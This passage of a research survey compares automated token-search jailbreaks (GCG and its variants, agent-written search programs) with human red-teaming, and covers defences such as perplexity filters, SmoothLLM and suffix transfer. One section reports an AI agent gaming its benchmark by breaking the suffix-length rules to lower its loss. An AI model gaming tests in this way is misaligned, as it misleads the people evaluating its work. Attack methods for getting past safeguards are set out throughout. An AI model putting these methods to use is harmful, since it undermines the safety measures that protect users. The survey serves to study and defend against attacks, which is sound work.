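A has the lower average loss, although B works on more requests. Xiao and colleagues therefore also considered how many requests had a loss below a threshold, and the average loss on the hardest half. The success rate was 55.0% when they used only the average loss to choose the final suffix, and 65.2% when they used it alone to choose the four suffixes to continue.

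The search time also fell from 471 to 195 minutes, which is harder to explain because the number of steps stayed the same. The paper attributes the drop to the division into stages, but running the short searches in parallel or a difference in the code could also account for it. The paper seems unfinished in places. The caption of an appendix table with results from a second model describes its standard deviations as placeholders.

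### Search algorithms written by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, try to improve the algorithms. An agent could read the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new program to search for suffixes, tested it under a fixed compute budget, looked at the result and tried again, typically for about 100 rounds.

The best programs from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests against an open model that OpenAI released for screening harmful messages. The best earlier algorithm succeeded on 47.5%. The 75% figure comes from the main results, but an appendix lists 40% for the same program without explaining the difference.

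To measure search ability separately from jailbreaking, Panfilov and colleagues also set a task with no harmful request. The program had at most 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find 15 tokens that made a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The table shows losses (lower is better) on targets that the agents had not seen. The "tuned" rows use settings that a standard optimisation tool chose over 100 trials.

| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 2 7B | Average over five models |
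|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| Hu and colleagues' continuous search | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 4.44 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Best earlier method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| One of the two best agent-written programs | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

GBDA and PEZ did badly here too, but the two newer continuous methods matched GCG on average. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test the newer methods, so the poor results they found for continuous search apply only to the older ones.

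Tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, about the same as the best untuned methods. Some of the published improvements over GCG may therefore reflect better settings rather than better algorithms. The agents' program was far ahead on Qwen2.5, but on Llama 2 it did no better than untuned GCG, even though the agents had used that model during development.

The gradient seems to matter more on this task than in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. The four gradient-free methods had average losses between 10.5 and 15.7, but they did not include RAL, and Panfilov and colleagues had removed the hand-written templates that one of the four normally uses. Random output is also a less natural reply than a compliant opening, so a random swap may be less likely to help.

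The agents made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The program in the table is based on Hu and colleagues' continuous search, with a gradient-rescaling method from another paper. An agent using a different language model, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as changing some tokens at random after many steps without improvement.

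Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both reached a lower loss when they had the whole collection of earlier methods than when they started with only GCG and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on the development targets was 0.12 with the collection and 2.12 without it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03.

One agent began to game the test when it ran out of real improvements. It used suffixes longer than the rules allowed and started new searches from the best suffix it had already found. These changes lowered the loss on the request used for development but did not help on new requests. The researchers excluded these programs from the results.

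### The shortcut that GPT-5.5 found

A simple solution to the random-token task is to ask the model to repeat the target. The suffix has 15 tokens and the target has 10, which leaves 5 for the instruction. The researchers therefore knew that a solution existed, as in the 2023 test with known solutions. Only GPT-5.5 found this solution. Within eight attempts, it wrote a program that put the target into the starting suffix. That program's loss on new targets was 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the best program that did not use this solution.

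A search that swaps tokens one at a time is unlikely to find this solution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, only about one 15-token suffix in 10⁴⁴ contains the ten target tokens in order. The search could still find it if each swap towards it lowered the loss. But an instruction to repeat something helps little without the text to repeat, and a few of the target tokens may not help much without the instruction. The search may therefore need to change several tokens at once, as in the earlier two-token example.

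GPT-5.5 skipped these intermediate suffixes by using the fact that a model can follow an instruction to repeat text. A human attacker has the same advantage over a token search. The task was to write a better search algorithm, so the researchers told GPT-5.5 to stop using this shortcut. The other agents may not have looked for a way around the search, so their failure to use the shortcut is harder to interpret.

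A suffix also does not have to be meaningful to reach low loss. The other agents' best programs came close to solving the task by adjusting tokens numerically. The shortcut does not solve jailbreaking either, because a safety-trained model can refuse an instruction to begin with agreement, as GPT-4 usually did in the 2023 tests.

Token searches sometimes produce meaningful text. Panfilov and colleagues also used their programs for prompt injection against a model trained to resist it, and the best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases. Many of the suffixes contained fragments resembling human-written instructions, as some GCG suffixes did in 2023.

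### Better targets, starting points and templates

In a second study, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the search algorithm fixed and tested eight variants of the attack, each with one other part changed. They used MAC on Gemma 3 12B, again with 15 requests and three random seeds. To score a suffix, they added it to 100 requests that the search had not used, and a grading model rated how far each reply complied.

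Three variants that changed the loss or added a term to it made little difference. One rewarded the suffix for attracting attention from the chat markers. This reward had produced more universal suffixes in Ben-Tov's earlier work, but its benefit seems to depend on the setting. In this comparison, it scored slightly below the standard attack when the search used one request, and reached about 1.5 times the standard attack's median score when the search used ten requests together.

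A better target prefix helped more. The researchers replaced the standard sentence of agreement with the opening that a version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed had given to the request. This raised the median score by more than 1.5 times. Gemma 3 may rarely write the standard sentence even when it would answer, in which case the search wastes effort on forcing that exact wording.

Starting the search from a hand-written instruction to comply instead of random tokens more than doubled the median score, but the results varied much more from run to run.

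*Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a search's starting point matters. On Llama 2, the loss before the first step predicted well how many steps an attack would need, with a median rank correlation of 0.74. The paper also found that as a search progresses, it tends to push the model's internal state in one consistent direction, away from refusal. A suffix that worked on an earlier request may therefore already push the state part of the way in that direction on a new one. The paper's method prepares several suffixes in advance, measures the loss of each on the new request with a single forward pass, and starts from the best one.

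The highest scores in Ben-Tov and Sharif's study came from placing the request and the suffix inside the hand-written template that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used with random search. Every suffix then scored above 60%. However, the template scored 72% with 20 exclamation marks in place of a searched suffix, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks without the template. In the single-request searches, optimisation added at most about six percentage points to the template's average score. Two of the versions that searched with ten requests together scored lower than the template alone.

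On this model, the hand-written template therefore mattered far more than the search, but on Llama 2 7B Chat the same template failed without a search.

### Five attacks with a shared limit on unlikely text

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) compared token searches with attacks that write readable text. A searched suffix can contain any string of tokens, while the readable attacks use a much narrower range of text, so the researchers made the comparison fairer by applying the same perplexity limit to all five attacks.

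The researchers measured perplexity without a language model, by counting how often one token follows another in about a trillion tokens of text. For each pair of adjacent tokens, let p be the fraction of the first token's appearances that are followed by the second. The perplexity of a passage is the geometric mean of 1/p over its pairs. For example, if three pairs have p values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the perplexity is (10 × 100 × 1,000)^(1/3) = 100. The limit was about 38,000 for any eight tokens in a row, loose enough to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. They adapted each attack to keep only candidates within the limit.

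The table gives average success rates on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests. BEAST is one of the beam-search algorithms in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison.

| Attack | No limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search inside a hand-written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens outperform attacks designed to produce readable text, even under a shared limit. The random search result is weak support, because the attack uses Andriushchenko and colleagues' template and the study does not report how well the template works alone. The GCG result is better evidence because GCG uses no such template, and it did better than PAIR on nine of the ten models within the limit.

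That comparison is also limited because all the models had Llama 2's strict system prompt, which AutoDAN is known to handle badly. The researchers counted FLOPs, but each attack had its own stopping rule, so they did not all use the same number. PAIR might have done better with more attempts.

Two of the researchers labelled 2,000 replies without knowing which attack had produced them. Compared with those labels, the judge missed 18% of the real successes and counted 4% of the failures as successes. The paper gives these error rates for all the attacks together, so we can't tell whether the judge was equally accurate for gibberish and readable prompts.

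## People and automated attacks measured side by side

Few researchers have tested people and automated attacks on the same targets, and their results conflict. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), however, people succeeded in all 29 scenarios and an automated search in 69% of them. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams counted success in different units.

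An example with invented numbers shows how much the unit of comparison matters. Suppose ten people and one program attack the same 100 requests. Each person spends 15 minutes and 20 prompts on every request, costs $40 an hour, and succeeds on 40 requests. Together, the ten people succeed on 90. The program runs once per request and succeeds on 60. Each run takes 5 minutes, 500 prompts and $0.50 of computing.

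| Unit | People | Program | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 1,000 prompts | 20 | 1.2 | People |
| Requests on which a single attacker succeeds | 40% | 60% | Program |
| Requests on which at least one attacker succeeds | 90% | 60% | People |
| Successes per hour for a single attacker | 1.6 | 7.2 | Program |
| Cost per success | $25 | $0.83 | Program |

### Fixed templates and live attackers

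*HarmBench*, the broadest comparison on jailbreaks, used a fixed set of templates that people had shared online, similar to the DAN prompts, as its human-written baseline. It inserted each harmful request into these templates, and no live attacker adapted them to the model or the request. GCG, by contrast, ran a new search for each request on each model.

The table gives success rates in percent. The averages cover the 19 open models on which the benchmark's creators ran GCG.

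| Attack | Average, 19 open models | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 29 | 21.3 | 33.0 |
| Hand-written templates | 34 | 24.5 | 2.8 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 45 | – | – |
| PAIR | 46 | 46.8 | 35.0 |
| Tree of Attacks | 51 | 47.7 | 39.2 |
| GCG, one suffix per request | 54 | – | – |

On the open models, the templates raised the success rate by about five percentage points over the plain request. GCG's shared suffix, the closest automated counterpart because it is also one text used for many requests, raised it by about 16 points. On the November version of GPT-3.5, putting a request into a template cut the success rate from 33.0% to 2.8%. This fits Shen and colleagues' suggestion that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreak texts themselves.

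The template figures also seem to be averages over several templates. The benchmark has 100 copyright requests, so a single template would give a whole-number percentage, but the published rates include values such as 1.4%. An attacker can pick the best template, which in Shen and colleagues' tests did much better than the average one. *HarmBench* therefore measures how well typical old templates work, which may be far below what a skilled person could achieve.

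Li and colleagues tested human attackers on 240 of the benchmark's requests. The targets included three versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. One used circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Another used latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to withstand changes to its internal state. The third, DERTA, was trained to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, at the benchmark's default settings.

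| Defence | People | Best automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People succeeded more often against every defence than all six automated attacks combined. They also succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, a closed model with a related defence. Cygnet's developers reported a 0% success rate for the automated attacks in their paper, but they may have used a different system prompt, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

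The judging did not favour the human attackers, because a jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o approved it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had accepted. But the human attackers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with one message. They could also choose among three temperatures, and on some requests a second person tried too. Li and colleagues warn readers not to treat the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior.

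A later result suggests that the gap came more from these six attacks than from automation in general. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against circuit breakers and report a 100% success rate on *HarmBench* requests. The attacker model had 160 tries per request (five in each of 32 sessions), far more than the average number of prompts in Li and colleagues' successful conversations. No people attacked circuit breakers in the later study, so it does not show how they would have done with a similar number of tries.

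Effort also differed in Li and colleagues' experiment on the model that was supposed to have lost its hazardous biological knowledge. People recovered answers to about 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined, but they had no time limit and averaged more than five and a half hours per question.

### Counting attempts or counting attackers

Mulla and colleagues studied a much more varied group of attackers. They work at Dreadnode, a security company whose free website, Crucible, hosts puzzles about attacking AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles that involved language models. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a model reveal a secret it has been instructed to keep. Others involve making a model repeat an exact phrase or misuse a database. Most of the puzzles are not jailbreaks in the strict sense,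 because the models' developers had not trained them to refuse these requests.

Users could type into a chat window or write a program that sent prompts automatically. Mulla and colleagues calculated the headline success rates over pairs of one user and one puzzle, counting a pair as a success if the user ever solved the puzzle. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded. Of about 6,600 pairs, 347 involved some automation. That is 5.2%, so the paper's statement that 5.2% of users automated their attacks seems to describe pairs instead.

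Automated attacks look much less efficient per attempt than manual ones. The paper gives an average of 8.0 attempts for a manual session and 472.5 for an automated one. The automated average must be wrong, because 868 sessions of that size would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. If the manual average is right, manual sessions account for about 152,000 attempts, which leaves about 63,000 for the automated sessions, or 72 each. By this estimate, manual attackers made about 50 attempts for every puzzle they solved, and automated attackers made about 260. The estimate is rough, partly because some people used both methods on the same puzzle, but it suggests that automated attackers succeeded more often mainly because they tried many more prompts.

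Automated attacks may also have succeeded more often because more skilled or committed people chose to automate. Writing an attack program takes some of both, although Crucible supplied sample code. Mulla and colleagues did not measure skill, so their data cannot separate the effect of the program from the ability of the person who wrote it.

They suggest another source of bias: harder puzzles attract more automation. Based on the figures for individual puzzles, if the users who automated had succeeded at the manual rate for the same puzzles, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly the overall manual rate. The mix of puzzles therefore explains very little of the 22-point difference.

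Persistence probably explains more. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs which sessions were automated, and they started by labelling sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A visitor who gave up after three prompts therefore counted as a manual failure, while someone who kept going was more likely to count as automated. The median user made 18 attempts across all puzzles, and 41% of users never solved one. The labels for less obvious sessions are also uncertain, because two language models judged them and disagreed. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881.

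The gap almost disappears if all the users on each side count as one team. The manual team solved 28 of the 30 puzzles, and the team using some automation solved 29. The manual team had about 18 times as many pairs, but many of its members made little effort.

Developers who pay people to test their safeguards may count only some of the participants. In its count of attack attempts, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes only users who had more than 5% of their prompts blocked, to leave out people who were using the access for something else. Its test for success is also stricter than the one in Li and colleagues' study, where a complete answer to one question is enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires participants to find a universal jailbreak for eight harmful questions. An answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards, and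 the most serious category requires success on more than five of the eight questions.

### One search against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues counted the human attackers as one team. Their comparison covers only prompt injection, not jailbreaks. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out a user's task with tools such as email and calendars. Attackers succeed if the text they plant makes the agent carry out a different task.

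More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They saw the user's task and the attacker's task, and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. The automated attack was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new attack texts from earlier ones. Another model rated the texts from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after 800 queries. People and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, an agent model and usually a defence.

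In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%). But the search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each one. If 200 people each had only a 2% chance of success, at least one would still succeed about 98% of the time. More runs would help the search in the same way. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs and that several runs per scenario would probably have helped significantly.

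They also describe people as more efficient with queries, since the best participant needed as few as 50. But this comparison seems to count each person's queries separately. If 200 people send 50 queries each, they send 10,000 in total, compared with 800 for the search.

Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. A lead of two scenarios is too small to establish that the best people are better than the search. Participants could also spend as much or as little effort on a scenario as they liked, so it is unclear how hard each person tried.

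The 69% also depends on which agents and defences the shared scenarios included. In a larger test with 80 tasks per agent, the search succeeded on 99% of tasks against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% against GPT-5 Mini, although both used the same defence. The agents in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Success per submission is an even less reliable guide to how people did. It ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, depending on the agent and the defence. Nasr and colleagues report that people beat every challenge, so the 0.0% rates must be rounded. People can therefore be counted as succeeding in a scenario where fewer than one submission in 2,000 works.

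The competition rules also affected these rates. People scored more points for shorter attack texts, so many kept submitting after their first success. For three of the five defences in the published results, success per submission was higher on most agents with the defence than without it. This may be because different people took part, or because people reused what they had learned on the undefended version of the same task. The defences are unlikely to have made the agents easier to attack.

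### Hours and dollars

The published attack times are hard to interpret, although time should be easier to compare than attempts. In Mulla and colleagues' data, the median successful attack took 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes without. These medians make the manual attacks nearly eight times as fast, but the paper gives a ratio of 5.2. The comparison is also biased, because few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

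*AIRTBench* (2025) gave some of the Crucible puzzles to AI agents and reports that they were far faster than people. People who solved a puzzle called "fragile" took 195 hours on average, while three agents took less than three minutes. The human figures probably include breaks, because Mulla and colleagues, who used data from the same website, measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, even if the user went away for a week. The times also leave out people and agents who never solved the puzzle. On another puzzle, 99 of 444 people succeeded and none of the agents did.

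A fairer measure divides the total time spent, including time spent on failures, by the number of successes. The figures from Li and colleagues and *HarmBench* allow a rough estimate for jailbreaks. Suppose each human failure took a full half-hour session, and GCG needed 20 minutes on an A100 chip for each request, as *HarmBench* reports for models of similar size. Suppose also that a person is paid $40 an hour and the chip rents for $2 an hour.

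| Defence | People, time per success | GCG, time per success | People, cost per success | GCG, cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 42 minutes | 11.4 hours | $28 | $23 |
| DERTA | 17 minutes | 57 minutes | $11 | $1.90 |

People need less time per success than GCG on both defences, but they cost more. At the prices assumed here, people cost 6 times as much per success on DERTA and 1.2 times as much on circuit breakers, where GCG succeeded on only seven requests. If people were paid $30 an hour instead, they would be slightly cheaper than GCG on circuit breakers. Li and colleagues write that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. The difference here is smaller, even per request attempted, where people cost about 15 to 22 times as much.

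These estimates assume that the attacker wants to break as many requests as possible. An attacker with one request may care only about the chance of eventual success. If GCG's search always fails on that request, spending more on it will not help, and neither will spending more on a person who has run out of ideas.

### People who use automated attacks

In Mulla and colleagues' data, users who attacked a puzzle both by hand and with a program solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only a program. Users may have turned to a program after failing by hand, which would put more of the difficult cases in the mixed group. The lower rate therefore does not mean that manual work made the programs less effective.

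Human and automated attacks are worth combining. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural but highly effective prompts that white-box searches find. It also cites research in which the most capable attacker models did about as well as experienced human red teamers, so people's 2024 advantage over PAIR may not hold against newer attacker models.

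People can also reuse what a search has found. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a jailbreak contest in which participants could use attack texts from earlier automated searches. Conversations that relied mainly on such texts had the highest success rate of any category. The best category of hand-written attack succeeded 17.2% of the time. Role-play and fiction was the most popular category, accounting for 51% of all conversations. The contest has the same problem as the Crucible data, because participants chose their own methods and those who knew about searched prompts may also have been better attackers.

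*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) compares three automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using 18 *HarmBench* requests. GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of human-written templates and has a language model vary them. PAPILLON works similarly but starts with an empty pool. Like GCG, AttnGCG uses gradients to search for a suffix, but it also rewards suffixes that attract the model's attention.

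| Attack | Requests broken | Running time | Fees for the model that wrote the variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3.1 hours | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5.8 hours | $2.70 |
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6.4 hours | None |

GPTFuzzer's fees were about 3 cents per success, compared with 68 cents for PAPILLON. It was cheaper partly because it tried each new template on all 18 requests, while PAPILLON wrote separate ones for each request. It also had more chances to pass the final judge, a model called LlamaGuard. Martignago and colleagues gave LlamaGuard only the best reply from PAPILLON, but they kept giving it replies that GPTFuzzer's own judge had accepted until one passed.

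The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only 18 requests and one target model. Martignago and colleagues attribute GPTFuzzer's lead largely to its 25 human-written templates, but they did not test the templates without the search, so it is unclear how much the automated variations added. The 47 cents also excludes the time people spent writing the templates.

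## Detection and transfer of the two kinds of prompt

A hand-written jailbreak usually reads like an ordinary, if odd, message, while a suffix from a token search usually looks like a jumble of word pieces, code and punctuation. The token-forcing loss has no term for readability, and readable texts are a tiny share of all possible suffixes, so a search that keeps whatever lowers the loss nearly always produces gibberish. Defenders can use this difference to detect searched prompts, and it may also affect how well a prompt works on models other than the one it was made for.

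### Filtering by perplexity

A language model can measure how unlikely a text looks by giving each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a perplexity of about 4.6. If their probabilities are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the perplexity is 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

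*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), tested a perplexity filter on GCG suffixes with five small open models. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so those requests all passed. The filter blocked every attack on four of the models and 99% on the fifth.

A second version scored the prompt in pieces of ten tokens and blocked every attack on all five. This helps when a short suffix follows a long readable text. Suppose 80 readable tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2, and 20 gibberish tokens have an average of 8. The average for the whole prompt is 3.2, which gives an unremarkable perplexity of about 25, but the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 3,000.

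The filters also blocked harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the first version blocked 6% on average and the second 9%. The second version's highest rates were about 15% on Vicuna and 16% on Guanaco, another open chat model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, but thought the filter could work as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts on for further checks. The problem is worse if attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a searched suffix and the filter catches them all while blocking 9% of the rest, only about 1% of the prompts it blocks will be attacks.

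A filter like this has little to detect in a jailbreak written in good prose. The closest test used PAIR, in which a language model writes the prompts instead of a person. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success rate by 32% across four models, but cut GCG's to near zero.

### The cost of fluent suffixes

An attacker who knows about the filter can add a perplexity penalty to the loss to search for suffixes that are both effective and fluent. When Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG, they had trouble finding suffixes that were both. As they increased the penalty's weight, the success rate soon fell below that of the same requests with no suffix.

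With a small penalty and the best of three suffix lengths, 52% of attacks succeeded and 32% passed the ten-token filter. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% would do both. The penalty leaves far fewer acceptable suffixes, and they are harder to reach by changing one token at a time, because changing one token in a fluent sentence usually makes it no longer fluent.

How much effectiveness an attack loses by avoiding unlikely text depends on the search method. Basani and Zhang report that their search produces readable suffixes that still succeed. Attacks such as PAIR produce ordinary sentences from the start, and limiting unlikely text barely affected them in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison. A perplexity filter can therefore detect prompts from unconstrained token search, but it cannot in general distinguish automated attacks from human ones.

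### Why small edits break suffixes

Robey and colleagues found that GCG suffixes stop working when a few of their characters change. Unchanged suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Some kinds of random edit to 10% of a suffix's characters reduced these rates to below 1%. The paper's text lists these kinds as insertions and changes to one continuous stretch, but a figure caption lists replacements of scattered characters.

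The 20-token suffixes for Llama 2 averaged 95 characters, or a little under five per token. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, about eight of the 20 tokens will contain at least one change. The search chose those tokens for their combined numerical effect, and a different token in the same place may have a quite different effect. The same edits would damage as many words in prose, but models have seen plenty of misspellings in training, and a reader can often work out a damaged word from the words around it.

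SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence. It makes several copies of the prompt, alters each at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and the program returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the probability that N copies stop it is

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

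where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an attack that each edit defeats 80% of the time will fail 99.4% of the time. An attack that each edit defeats only 30% of the time will fail just 15% of the time. The vote therefore widens the gap between fragile and sturdy prompts.

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee against suffix attacks by assuming that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix have changed and works otherwise. They call this a simplification, since real attacks have no such sharp threshold. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic guarantee for the same defence.

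With more than six copies of each prompt and scattered character replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, which is consistent with prose surviving edits better, but it cut PAIR's rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. PAIR's prompts again stand in for hand-written ones, which might do better or worse.

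The defence multiplies the computation needed for each reply and makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and edits to 5% of characters, Llama 2's score on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also warns that character edits can make ordinary requests unintelligible. With heavier edits, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and Robey and colleagues note that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected the same judging error with gibberish prompts.

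A gentler change splits the same text into smaller tokens. When Jain and colleagues did this at random, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Some of the suffixes' effect therefore depended on how their characters were split into tokens.

Paraphrasing works even better against GCG. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell to 5%, the same as with no suffix, although the quality of answers to ordinary requests also fell by roughly 10% to 15%. In Shen and colleagues' study, however, paraphrasing restored some of the success of hand-written jailbreaks that OpenAI had apparently blocked. Hand-written jailbreaks work largely through their meaning, which a paraphrase can keep.

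### GCG's transfer results in 2023

GCG needs gradients, so an attacker targeting a commercial chatbot has to search on an open model and rely on the suffix transferring. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco models together, and tested the suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
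|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The rates in the last row are the best known, but they are based on four tries per request. No single suffix succeeded on more than 35% of requests to GPT-4. PaLM-2, a Google model, also generated eight replies to each prompt, any of which could count as a success. The paper's table lists 46.9% for GPT-4, but its text says 53.6%.

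Joining the suffixes helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the long suffix and asked for clarification.

Zou and colleagues also tracked transfer during one search. In the first half, the loss on the open models fell sharply and the success rate on commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss kept falling slowly, but the success rate on commercial models began to drop. They suspect overfitting. Early in the search, a swap may help by exploiting something many models have in common. Once those gains run out, the search can still reduce the loss by exploiting quirks of the open models. Suppose a late swap lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.5 on Vicuna but raises it from 3.0 to 3.4 on GPT-4. The search accepts the swap because it measures loss only on the open models. The suffix with the lowest loss may therefore not be the one that transfers best.

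The rate on GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna, whose developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, is partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers working on images had already found that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues proposed this explanation and suggested testing it by making similar copies of other models.

### Later tests of transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the searches with the same combinations of open models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They found some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but none on average to Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B or one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

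The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues also found that suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, though hardly to GPT-4. They averaged over three suffixes and subtracted the success rate without a suffix, while Zou and colleagues reported the best suffix or counted a success if any of them worked. If three suffixes raise the success rate by 60, 3 and 0 points, the best result is 60 and the average is 21. The best result matters more to an attacker who can try several suffixes, but GCG reliably produces transferable suffixes only if the average is high.

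The models that resisted transfer had received safety training based on preferences, such as RLHF. Models that had only learned to imitate good replies were much easier to attack. But GCG often failed on the resistant models even when it searched on them directly. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it raised the success rate by only four percentage points on average. A suffix that barely works on the model it was found on is unlikely to work on another, so transfer failed partly because the search had not found strong suffixes.

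Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 than from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar models share weaknesses. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found which 100 others each model represents most similarly to each prompt. If two models' lists for a prompt share 60 entries, the overlap is 60 out of 140 different entries, or 0.43. They then ran 33 known jailbreak strategies on 20 open models. A prompt's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were less similar.

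The researchers also trained three open models to imitate other open models' answers to harmless requests. GCG suffixes made on each imitator after this training transferred better to the model it had imitated than suffixes made on the same imitator before training. This supports the Vicuna explanation, although the experiment did not include GPT-3.5.

More recent commercial models have resisted suffixes found using small open models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and tested the resulting strings on seven other models. They studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, and used only tasks on which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. The table gives success rates in percent.

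| Model | Text made for one task | Text made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
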